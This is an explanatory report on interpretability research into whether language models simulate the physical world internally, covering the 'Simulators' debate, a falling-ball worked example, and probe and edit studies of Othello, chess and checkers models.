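# Do language models internally simulate the physical world? What the interpretability evidence shows

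## What is claimed, and what would count as an internal simulation

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a sequence. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, if the network learned from games, a single move. The language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals answer questions about dropped balls, spilled drinks and stacked boxes well enough that people have wondered how they do it. One suggestion is that the network runs a simulation. It would represent the situation somewhere in its layers, update that representation forward in time and produce its answer from the result. A rival suggestion is that the network stores a vast number of facts and rules of thumb about which words follow which, and answers from these without simulating how the situation changes.

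Researchers have since examined the inside of such networks and reported finding board positions in models trained on game moves, colour relations in models trained on text, and traces of changing situations in models that process stories. Whether any of this shows a simulation depends on what "simulation" means, and people in the debate have used the word in quite different ways.

### Predicting tokens and looking inside

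A language model is trained on ordinary text to predict each token from the ones before it. In "The ball hit the floor", it has to predict "ball" from "The", then "hit" from "The ball", and so on. Each time, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. The penalty depends only on how well the network predicts tokens, so if the network develops internal machinery for balls and floors, it does so because that machinery improves its predictions.

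A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. Given "The ball rolled off the", the network might assign a probability of 60 per cent to "table", 10 per cent to "roof" and small amounts to everything else. The pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and the numbers each layer computes are called activations. A layer may compute several thousand activations at the word "ball", and these will differ between a sentence about tennis and one about dancing. To write a longer text, a program picks one token from the prediction, adds it to the input and starts another forward pass.

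Activations are lists of numbers, and researchers usually find out what information they carry by using a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict one chosen property from them. To build a probe for whether a door is open, for example, a researcher runs thousands of short stories through the network, records the activations at the end of each, and fits a formula that predicts "open" or "shut" from those numbers alone. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of them. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations in the middle of a forward pass so that the probe's output switches from "open" to "shut", then checks whether the network continues the story as if the door were shut.

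A probe's success may reflect the probe more than the network. The story already contains everything needed to work out whether the door is open, so a powerful enough probe could work it out itself. Researchers therefore put more trust in linear probes, which are too weak to work out much. This problem came up early with a network trained on moves of the board game Othello. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that linear probes did poorly on this network, while more powerful ones did well.

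A network may also contain the information without using it. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises this objection to a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from a network's activations. He also mocks the map for putting dozens of cities in the Atlantic, but an inaccurate map is still a map, so this seems to me the weaker half of his case.

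Even if a network's activations correlate with places, its predictions may not depend on that correlation. Only an intervention can show whether they do. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) therefore turn to causal interventions for evidence about what these networks represent and compute.

### The claim in "Simulators"

Most talk of language models as simulators goes back to *Simulators*, a long post published in September 2022 by janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI-safety company Conjecture. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, stresses that the post came out before ChatGPT. The OpenAI GPT models that janus was writing about continued whatever text a user typed in.

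The older AI-safety literature described agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands and tools that serve a purpose. GPT could pass for any of these for a page or so. It could write a villain's part and then, just as fluently, the part of the detective who catches him. janus concluded that none of these categories fitted GPT and proposed "simulator" instead.

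The argument starts from the training penalty, −log p, which is lowest on average only when the network gives each possible next token its true probability (statisticians call such a penalty a proper scoring rule). The ideal end point of training is therefore a network that, given any opening text, assigns every continuation the probability it has in the process that produced the training text. janus calls this target the simulation objective. Anyone who has those probabilities can generate text indefinitely by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text. The closer the network comes to the ideal, the harder it is to tell its texts from real ones by any statistical test.

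janus then compares training on text to the work of physicists, who never observe a law of nature directly. They observe what followed from various starting points and infer a rule that covers all the cases. With unlimited observations from every possible starting point, a table of how often each outcome occurred would predict just as well as the law, which is a compressed form of that table. In the same way, janus writes, the penalty pushes a network to "reverse-engineer the (semantic) physics of the training distribution". The word "semantic" matters because the state in this physics is the text so far. Each time step adds one token, and GPT supplies the law that makes some tokens likelier than others.

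On this view, the law is separate from the things that obey it, which janus calls simulacra. An example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under fixed rules. The glider is a pattern that moves across the grid, but it is not part of the rules. When a student fails an exam, nobody blames the laws of physics, although the pen moved according to those laws. In the same way, janus thinks it is odd to conclude that "GPT" lacks some knowledge because one character in one generated text got a question wrong.

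About how the network arrives at its probabilities, janus claims next to nothing. The post even lists reasons for caution. Most texts leave out facts that shaped what came next, so the words badly underdetermine the events behind them. Several different "laws" might fit the training data equally well and then part ways on new cases. And only for synthetic data, where somebody wrote the generating rule, does anyone know what the true rule is. (That last remark goes some way to explain why so much of the later laboratory work uses board games.)

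Other passages invite a stronger reading. janus describes GPT as a compression of the universe into a generative rule, and expects AI with "a rich enough model of the world" to project human behaviour forward in time. Picturing a small Earth simulated inside the network misreads the post, but the mistake is understandable.

### The dispute over the post

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, later reviewed it and called its core thesis wrong. He defines a simulator as a process that predicts a system by learning its transition function, the rule that takes the system from one moment to the next, and applying it repeatedly until it reaches the time in question. He would be surprised if GPT worked like that. A network that simulated the whole Earth, including the people writing its training data, would predict the data perfectly, but it would need far more computation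 than is feasible.

Habryka's best example uses a hash function, which scrambles a text into a string of characters and is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. Suppose a web page gives the scrambled string first and the original text after it. The writer had the original, computed the string, and pasted the two in reverse order. A network that processes text from left to right gets the string first and has to predict the original. Repeating the writer's steps doesn't help, because they start from the text the network has to predict. Habryka infers that much of next-token prediction is ordinary problem-solving, aimed at whatever the next token requires. He compares this to actors, who think about the historical period, solve a character's problem using their own knowledge, and then present the solution as something the character might have thought of.

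The hash example rules out simulating the author as a method that works for every problem. But GPT cannot undo hashes either, so the example is about what the training task demands and leaves open what any actual network does. A network could still simulate a falling ball when the text describes one, and solve other problems by other means. Habryka himself expects that some simulation probably goes on.

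Charlie Steiner, an AI-alignment researcher, replied with two readings of the sentence "GPT is a simulator". On the reading he considers correct, the simulation is the process of sampling text, the text is the simulated world, and GPT encodes the rule that takes one state of the text to the next. He considers it a mistake to read the sentence as meaning that GPT internally represents the physical state of the Earth, applies learned dynamics to get a future state, and predicts the next token from that. The first reading can be called output-level simulation, and it implies nothing about mechanism. janus seems to agree with Steiner, and has since written that the post mostly makes obvious and uncontroversial points and that people who find it controversial have mostly misunderstood it.

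Habryka still objected that if the text counts as the world, then almost any system that feeds its output back into its input is a simulator, including AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that looks ahead through possible moves in board games. He asked what the label predicts. Steiner answered that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue in Carlsen's style, because its training rewards winning moves, whereas a network trained on prediction bases its output on whatever comes before. That is a real difference in behaviour, but it is no evidence about what happens within a forward pass, and Steiner does not offer it as such.

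Some readers did take the further step. The forum's reference page on "simulator theory" described what language models learn from a large body of text as "the mechanics underlying our world". One of the post's defenders conceded that this was an overclaim. Habryka reports meeting people who had inferred from the post that language models could never outdo humans at any task, because they only simulate human thinking.

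A commenter with a doctorate in molecular dynamics objected that simulating physical laws is hard, that people are poor at it too, and that training would more likely produce shortcuts and rules of thumb. The reply was that janus had meant a physics of text, and that even a network that had somehow learned microscopic physics could hardly ever use it, because text does not specify the microscopic state. "The glass fell off the table" leaves open the weight of the glass, its spin, the hardness of the floor and the position of every molecule involved. The network has to infer the situation from the words and work at a coarser level, with a glass, a table, a floor and a fair chance of breakage. So if there is an internal simulation, its variables will be coarse, describing things like the glass and the table rather than their atoms.

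The thread contains very little evidence from inside a network. The participants reason from the training penalty, the number of parameters in a network compared with the number of synapses in a brain, and samples of generated text. One of them gave GPT-3 the opening moves 1.e4 c5 2.d4 cxd4 and got back a long game of chess. He took this as a sign that something was tracking the board, although illegal moves appeared towards the end. They actually begin by move 13, when Black's queen moves to c8, a square Black's own bishop has occupied since the start. The sample is compatible with a decent but imperfect record of the position, and equally with a good memory for how written chess games tend to look. On the sceptical side, the molecular-dynamics commenter cited a finding that GPT's accuracy at multiplication depends on how often the numbers occur in its training data, which is also evidence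 from outputs. Habryka came closest to interpretability (the study of networks' inner workings), but he offered only a forecast. He said that even with superb tools he would be surprised to find a part of the network whose structure matched, in much detail, the mind of the person whose writing it was continuing.

The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. One participant proposed distinguishing simulation from emulation. He would say that a government weather service emulates the atmosphere, because its program divides the air into many cells and computes what happens in each. GraphCast, a DeepMind network that learned to forecast from past weather, only simulates the atmosphere in his sense, because it reproduces the behaviour without the underlying process. The distinction is useful, but most scientists would call the cell-by-cell program a simulation, and this report follows their usage.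 Internal simulation here means computing a prediction inside the network by representing a system's state and advancing that state with a rule that mirrors the system's own. The state consists of the facts at one moment that matter for what can happen next, such as the position and velocity of a ball in flight.

### Grades of world model

In a 2024 essay, *Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building*, Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, described some of the many possibilities between a stored fact and a simulation. In a talk from the same year, *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) addressed the underlying question of whether networks trained to generate text build representations of what the text means, and perhaps of the world it describes. He opened the talk with an old example in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has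 one. To follow even this short exchange, a reader must distinguish the top Jack owns from one that nobody has bought yet.

Andreas's essay orders models by the questions they help to answer, and Mitchell uses the solar system to explain this scheme in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The most basic model is a look-up table, a fixed list of questions with memorised answers, which is useless for any other question. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun and which is largest, but not where Mercury and Earth will be relative to each other tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, can show that. But its motions are built in, so it cannot show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A gravitational simulator can also answer that question, because it computes the motions from the forces.

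Mitchell places the evidence about language models on this scale. Relations among words that arise from co-occurrence statistics (counts of which words appear near each other) are map-like. A network that keeps track of who is doing what in a story has something closer to an orrery. She knows of little evidence for detailed causal simulators in language models. She also asks what inside a network would read such a map or orrery, since both are tools that need a user.

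"World model" has no agreed meaning. Some of the definitions that Mitchell collects require a representation that preserves causal structure, and one explicitly refers to internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, use the term more narrowly for a model that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes one of the less demanding definitions. A network's internal state contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps that state to a homomorphic image of the system that produced the data, meaning a simplified copy that keeps the system's relevant structure. The paper presents this as largely a reframing of work on linear probes, and identifies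 it with the map in Andreas's scheme. Under this definition, a world model need not simulate anything. Below, the term means any internal representation of a system's state or structure that a network uses for prediction.

### A ball dropped from 20 metres

Suppose someone asks a language model how long a ball takes to fall 20 metres, ignoring air resistance, and the model correctly answers "about 2.02 seconds". It could have reached this answer in several ways.

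The network may have stored the answer. Twenty metres is a common height in physics exercises, and "2.02 s" could simply be the token sequence that tends to follow. Or the network may have stored neighbouring cases and averaged them. A fall of 19 metres takes 1.97 seconds and a fall of 21 metres takes 2.07 seconds, which average 2.02.

The model may apply the textbook formula t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a height of 20 metres, that gives √(40/9.81), or 2.02 seconds. This calculation uses the starting height and the strength of gravity, but it doesn't track the ball's position as it falls.

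It may instead step through the fall, starting with a height of 20 metres and a speed of zero. For every hundredth of a second, it adds 0.0981 metres per second to the speed, then subtracts the new speed times 0.01 from the height. After 100 steps, the ball is at about 15.05 metres and moving at 9.81 metres per second. After 201 steps, the ball is 8 centimetres above the ground, and step 202, at 2.02 seconds, takes it below ground level.

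All of these produce the same text, so the correct answer does not reveal the mechanism. Altered questions reveal more.

| Question | True value | Stored answer | Formula √(2h/g) | Steps of 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped from 20 m on Earth | 2.02 s | 2.02 s | 2.02 s | 2.02 s |
| The same drop on the Moon (g = 1.62) | 4.97 s | none | 4.97 s | 4.97 s |
| Thrown downwards at 5 m/s | 1.57 s | none | 2.02 s (wrong) | 1.57 s |
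| Height one second after the drop | 15.10 m | none | none | 15.05 m |

The formula doesn't include a starting speed, so it fails on the thrown ball. The stepping method handles every case in the table, but with small errors that depend on the step size. With steps of a tenth of a second, it gives a landing time of 2.0 seconds instead of 2.02. Such errors can be better clues to a mechanism than correct answers.

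Even so, altered questions cannot settle whether a network simulates, because it might also have stored the thrown case or learned a longer formula that includes the starting speed. The Moon question also shows that Andreas's grades don't measure internal simulation. He reserves counterfactuals such as "What if gravity were weaker?" for simulators, but a one-line formula answers that question without simulating anything. His grades depend on what a model can help to answer. Testing a claim of internal simulation requires looking inside the network to see how it reaches its answers.

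### Five conditions

A network internally simulates a physical system, in the full sense, if five conditions hold.

1. Researchers can read the system's state from the activations.
2. The network uses that state, so that changing it changes the output to match.
3. The network updates the state by a rule that mirrors the system's own.
4. The rule carries over to unfamiliar cases.
5. The variables are physical ones, such as position, velocity or mass.

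Researchers use probes to test whether the state can be read from the network's activations, and interventions to test whether the network uses it. For the ball, a probe would have to recover height and speed. If a researcher then changed the encoded height from 20 metres to 45, the predicted time should rise from 2.02 seconds to about 3.03. A change in the output that didn't match this prediction would prove little, because random changes to the activations usually alter the output too.

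The updating condition is the heart of the matter, and a little notation helps. Write s for the system's state and T for its transition rule, so that T(s) is the state one moment later. Write a for the network's activations, r for the readout that recovers the state from them, and F for the network's own computation that turns earlier activations into later ones. The rule inside mirrors the rule outside if

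r(F(a)) = T(r(a)).

This condition holds when letting the network compute and then reading out the state gives the same result as reading out the state and then applying the laws of motion. A network can meet the conditions on reading and use without meeting this one. For example, it might work out each new situation from the whole text instead of carrying a state forward.

The rule must carry over to new cases because networks have often looked competent for bad reasons. Mitchell recalls one that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions and treated a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photographs. Another network played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle a few pixels up or down. Language models may contain what researchers call a bag of heuristics, many local rules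 that each work in some range of cases and together give mostly correct answers without a general rule. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) found that models can do well on existing tests for a world model and still fail at tasks that differ only subtly from the ones they handle.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to the difference between Kepler's and Newton's accounts of the planets. Both worked about equally well on the planets, but Newton's ideas also worked on new tasks. Tests confined to planetary orbits could not have distinguished the two accounts, just as questions about balls dropped from rest cannot distinguish the formula from the stepping method, however many we ask.

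Board games don't meet the requirement of physical variables. An Othello position is a state, and placing a disc changes it by a definite rule, but that rule doesn't involve physical quantities such as mass or velocity. A network that met the other four conditions on Othello would show that next-token training can produce an internal simulation of something, but not that it can simulate moving objects. Findings about colour words fail a different condition, because how closely orange resembles red is a fixed relation with no next state to compute.

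There is a strict and a looser way to take the updating condition. Taken strictly, it demands explicit steps in time. Successive activations, in successive layers or at successive tokens, must hold the ball's state at successive moments, with T leading from each to the next. The looser version accepts any computation that preserves the dynamics, including one that jumps straight to a later moment. For a ball at height y with upward velocity v, the state after a time t is

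y + vt − ½gt² and v − gt.

A network that computed this in one step would have no intermediate states to find. It would still preserve the dynamics, which can be checked by confirming that two one-second jumps give the same result as one two-second jump. For a fall from 20 metres, both give a height of 0.38 metres above the ground. The formula for the landing time fails even the looser version, because it never gives a height or a speed for any moment of the fall.

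The looser version is the fairer test for a single forward pass. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so at one step per layer it could not fit the 202 steps of the falling ball. It could fit twenty coarser steps, but the ball would land 0.02 seconds early. A model that writes out its working (a chain of thought) before it answers has no such limit, because it can write down each intermediate height and speed and read them back in the next pass. But the stepping then takes place in the text, so it is simulation at the level of the output. Failure to find time steps in the layers would therefore count against the strict version only. A network that jumped correctly from any starting state to any later moment would still be simulating the ball in the looser sense.

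## Reading and editing board positions inside game-trained models

Board games are the most favourable test of whether a model simulates the world internally. A short program can compute the exact board position from the moves, so researchers can check whatever they read from a network's activations against the right answer. Most of this work uses Othello and builds on a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained only on lists of moves.

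### Othello's flipping rule

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with four discs, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4 (letters are rows and numbers are columns). Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of its own colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour.

Suppose a game begins C5, C6, D6. Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against the black one on E5, so D5 turns black. White's reply on C6 traps D5 along the diagonal that ends at E4, turning it white again. Black's move to D6 then traps it against D4 and turns it black. The disc has changed colour three times, but D5 never appears in the list of moves, so anyone reading the list has to work out its colour from the moves on other squares.

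The colour of that disc affects which moves are legal next. After C5 and C6, D5 is white, and Black's only legal moves are C7, D6, E3 and F4. If D5 were black, D6 would trap no white discs and become illegal, while B7 and F3 would become legal.

### A network that learned from move lists

Li and colleagues used a small GPT-style model with eight layers and 512 activations per layer at each move. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can move to. They trained one copy on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input did not specify that there was a board, that C5 is next to D5 or that two players were taking turns.

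They then gave the network the beginnings of games it had not seen and checked whether the move it gave the highest probability was legal. That move was illegal 93.29% of the time for an untrained copy, 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games, and 0.01% for the copy trained on random games.

Twenty million games cover only a tiny fraction of possible Othello games, but the network might still have relied on long stretches of memorised play. To test this, the team removed every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and trained a new copy. Its error rate on games opening with C5 was still only 0.02%, though it had no chance to memorise them. The team notes that other openings can lead to some of the same positions, but the network receives only the moves as input. The result suggested that it had learned something about the rules, so the team next tested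 whether it also represented the board internally.

### Reading the board

The team trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty from the activations of a single layer. Each probe was a small two-layer nonlinear network. On the untrained network, the probes misread 26.2% of squares, or about 17 per board. On the network trained on random games, the error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer, or about one square per board. On the championship network, the error at the best layer was 9.4%, or six squares per board.

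Probes could read almost three-quarters of the squares from an untrained network because even random layers pass on some information about which moves have occurred, and much of the board follows from that. To measure how much, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a predictor that uses which player placed a disc on each square, and how long ago, but never turns a disc over. It classified about 80% of squares correctly. A probe's accuracy is evidence that the network tracks flips only if it is clearly higher than that. The nonlinear probes that Li's team trained reached 98.3%, but their linear probes never got above 79.6%.

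### Why "mine" and "yours" worked where black and white failed

Li's team concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that linear probes had done poorly because the discs were labelled black and white. The network predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which of the discs around it belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. They therefore relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes on the same network then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, against about 75% with the black and white labels.

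The relabelling makes such a difference because of a simple piece of arithmetic. Let u be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when u and p have the same sign, so its colour is the product u × p. If the network stores u and p separately, a linear probe for "black" can only compute a score of the form

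αu + βp + γ

and needs this to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

| Turn | Disc belongs to | Colour | The probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | black | α + β + γ > 0 |
| White | opponent | black | −α − β + γ > 0 |
| Black | opponent | white | −α + β + γ < 0 |
| White | player to move | white | α − β + γ < 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives 2γ > 0, and adding the last two gives 2γ < 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy both. A simple nonlinear probe can separate the colors, because max(0, u + p) + max(0, −u − p) equals 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

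The 75% also fits this account. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are empty. These are easy to identify because a square outside the centre is empty until its name appears in the move list. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 73.5% of the time.

The linear result also helps address the worry that a powerful probe may learn the task itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises this worry about the original Othello study, and Garg traces the general point to Hewitt and Liang (2019). Their remedy is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels that the network had no reason to represent, and trusts the real result only if the probe does much better on the real labels. Li's team instead used an untrained network for comparison, which doesn't rule out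 that training might have made the moves easier for a probe to work with even if the network doesn't compute the board.

The nonlinear probes probably did some of the computation themselves. Karvonen's *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* repeats Nanda's guess that they combined "whose turn is it?" with "whose disc is it?", as in the formula above. That is one small step per square, though, and far simpler than tracing captures through a whole game. A linear probe cannot do even that step, so it can succeed only if the activations already contain the board, or something very close to it. Garg's linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between his predictor without flips and a perfect score.

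### Editing the board

To test whether the predictions depend on this board, Li and colleagues intervened on the activations. In the example above, they would keep C5 and C6 as the input but adjust the network's activations in small steps until the probe for D5 switched from white to black. If the predictions depend on the board, they should now exclude D6 and favour B7 and F3.

Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer turned the edited disc back to its original colour. The activations at earlier moves still represented the unedited game, and later layers drew on them. The team therefore repeated the edit at successive layers, and got the best results by editing five in a row.

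To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board and took that many of the network's most likely moves. They then added up the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors across 1,000 edits, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited predictions against the edited boards. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means about one illegal move for every 17 edits.

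Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors with these edits, compared with 2.59 without them. These cases impress me most because the training data cannot contain any continuation from such a board, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the discs the edit made it represent.

The team also tested which discs mattered for a particular move by editing each square in turn and recording how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to predict players who care about more than legality.

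Linear probes made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without an edit, and removing a disc gave 0.02, against 2.73. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh et al., 2023) also found a linear board representation that influences the moves, and reports that it depends on the layer and the size of the network. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits in networks trained on games with different sets of rules. Directions from a probe trained on one game worked nearly as well in another.

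### Can an edit mislead?

An edit can produce the predicted output through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Suppose one direction in the activations tracks the colour of a disc but no later layer uses it, while another direction normally stays constant but has a strong effect on the output. An edit along a mixture of the two could change the output as predicted, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network relies on the first direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this problem for activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another.

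The problem is most serious when the predicted change is simple, such as one word replacing another. In Othello, the correct change depends on the edited disc and all the discs around it, so it differs from board to board. A route the model doesn't normally use could hardly get thousands of these changes right unless it also applied the rules of Othello to the rest of the board. So I think the edits show that later layers can derive legal moves from a represented position. It is less clear whether they always do so in normal play.

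The probe is also unlikely to be working out the board from legal moves that the network found in some other way, though a list of legal moves does reveal a good deal about the position. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which all 64 squares were readable with the first layer at which the legal moves were correct. For roughly the first 30 moves of a game, the legal moves became correct no earlier than the board became readable.

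In the second half of the game, however, the legal moves increasingly appeared before the board state. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may be able to find them with something simpler than the full board. Edits still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average, and the team suggested that the network runs several mechanisms in parallel. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The late-game result suggests that this account is too simple, as do the many local rules that researchers have since found inside the network.

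### Human games, chess and checkers

The network trained on championship games was clearly worse than the one trained on random games, both at playing legal moves and at representing the board. This matters because ordinary text resembles championship play more than random play. People write for a purpose and don't choose evenly among all grammatical continuations. Karvonen made this point about code, which nobody can generate by sampling evenly from all possible programs. If board representations appeared only in networks trained on random games, Othello would tell us little about models trained on text.

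Karvonen suspected that the championship network had too little data. He turned to chess, where human games are plentiful, and trained networks on either 16 million games from the website Lichess or 5 million games played by the chess program Stockfish. The networks received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. After a day of training, a network with 50 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) played at about 1300 Elo, the standard chess rating, which is respectable for an amateur, and about 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not reciting memorized games.

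A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in two colours, so a probe has 13 options. Linear probes classified 98.6% of squares correctly in the network trained on human games and 99.2% in the one trained on Stockfish games, against about 71% in untrained networks. As in Othello, this accuracy depended on labelling pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, and it was 86% when they were labelled white or black.

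So a network can build a readable board from games that people played, without needing random ones. It is unclear whether a shortage of data held back the championship Othello network, because Karvonen changed the game and the size of the network along with the amount of data. The obvious comparison would be to train an Othello network on random games cut down to the size of the championship set and then probe it, but none of these studies did that.

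Human games also contain information about player skill, which random games lack. A probe of the trained network could tell players rated below 1516 from those rated above 2029 with 89% accuracy, compared with 66% for an untrained network. A player's skill helps predict their next move, as does the position of the pieces. Karvonen's post includes no edits, a weakness he acknowledges and took up in a follow-up. He also wondered whether the network looks ahead to future positions, which others have since studied in chess networks.

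The evidence from checkers is much weaker. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained some networks on 22,607 human games and others on 16 million random games. Their best linear probes reached about 87% accuracy, compared with about 76% for probes on networks with random weights. They describe probe accuracy as a weak signal, and they did not edit the networks' internal board positions.

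Their results also don't fit together very well. The eight-layer network trained on human games produced almost entirely legal play, while the one trained on random games produced few legal moves, yet the probes read the board about equally well from both. The human-trained network may have played legally partly because it had memorized games. Under the stated training schedule of 600,000 steps with 100 sequences each, it would have gone through its small collection of human games more than 2,600 times. The researchers tested it by letting it generate games from scratch, and a network can score well on such a test by repeating games it knows.

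Converting the accuracies into misread squares per board makes the studies easier to compare, but the games differ in difficulty and the Othello figures come from nonlinear probes.

| Study | Training games | Misread squares per board | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Othello | 20 million random | 1.1 of 64 | 17 |
| Li and colleagues, Othello | 112,000 championship | 6.0 of 64 | 17 |
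| Karvonen, chess | 16 million human | 0.9 of 64 | 19 |
| Karvonen, chess | 5 million by Stockfish | 0.5 of 64 | 19 |
| Joshi and colleagues, checkers | 22,607 human | 4.3 of 32 | 7.8 |

### Seven models and "unsupervised grounding"

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the Othello result depends on one small network. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Versions first trained on ordinary text reached the same level, but with less Othello data they mostly did worse than versions trained from scratch. This replicates the legal-move result across quite different designs.

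Yuan and Søgaard also claim that the models reach up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which they consider considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies offered. This score measures how similar two models' activations are after one set is mapped onto the other, and does not compare either model's internal board with the real one. Yuan and Søgaard took the final-layer activations of two models and learned a linear mapping from one model's activations to the other's, without using information about which activations came from the same position. They then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's, which is 100% when both point in exactly the same direction. The activations may match because both models represent the board, but also because both represent the recent moves or share a mistake.

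The paper's unsupervised agreement scores range from 72.6% to 97.2%, with the highest between BART and Mistral. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. After 20,000 random games, BART and Mistral each still chose an illegal move about a third of the time. Since two models that play this badly can agree so closely, high agreement is not evidence of an accurate board. To judge whether a network represents the position, I would put far more weight on the linear probes and the edits.

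### Why a board is an easy case

An Othello position has 64 squares with three possible values each, which 512 activations can easily represent. The moves also determine the position completely, so the input is missing no information. Most importantly, in random games every prediction depends on the position.

Training heavily penalizes a network for getting even one disc's color wrong. After C5 and C6, the four legal moves are equally likely, so the ideal prediction gives each of them 25%, for a penalty of −log 0.25, or 1.39. A network that wrongly represented D5 as black would treat D6 as illegal. If it gave D6 a probability of only 1%, its penalty would be 4.6 whenever D6 was the next move. That happens in a quarter of such games, so training has many opportunities to correct the mistake.

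Stories about physical objects specify the state much less fully than Othello moves do. The story of the glass that fell off the table leaves out many details, and heights and speeds can take any value in a continuous range. The next token is often a word like "and" or "the", which the network can predict without representing where the glass is. The network may still represent the glass, but doing so improves its predictions less than tracking the board does in Othello, and researchers have no exact record to compare the representation with. The Othello results show that next-token training can produce an internal model of a situation that the input never displays, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary text.

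The Othello network trained on random games clearly meets the first two of the five conditions. Researchers can read its state, and edits show that its predictions depend on that state. The chess networks meet the first condition, but probes alone can't show whether they meet the second. The checkers networks only partly meet the first.

Whether these models meet the updating condition remains open. If a probe reads the correct board after every move, its readings will follow the rules of the game from one move to the next, even if the network rebuilds the whole board from the move list each time. The networks cannot update the board strictly move by move over a full game, because each layer takes input only from the layer below, at the current move and earlier ones. Passing the board from one move to the next would therefore take one layer each time, and an eight-layer network would run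 out after a handful of moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating this way over a full game would need about 60 layers.

They did, however, find that the network also represents which discs the latest move turned over, which looks like part of an update. A linear probe can identify these discs very reliably. When the team removed this signal for one such disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc had not turned. Measured against those legal moves, the predictions averaged 0.486 errors with the edit and 1.686 without it. The turned discs make up most of the difference between one board and the next, so the network computes at least some of what a transition rule would supply. Probes for the finished position cannot show how the network combines this information with the rest of the board.

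The network meets the fourth condition within limits. It handled an opening missing from its training data and boards that no game can reach, but the rules and the 8 by 8 board stayed the same. Tests that compare different move sequences leading to the same position are more demanding. No board game meets the last condition, which requires physical variables.

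## Comparing the geometry of colour words with human colour vision

Colour words relate more directly to the physical world than board games do, and psychologists have measured in detail how similar colours look to people. If a network trained only on text has activations for "red", "orange" and "blue" that relate to one another as the colours do, it has learned part of the structure of the visible world without any images. Researchers have run similar tests on colours, places, dates, musical chords and stars.

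### Comparing distances

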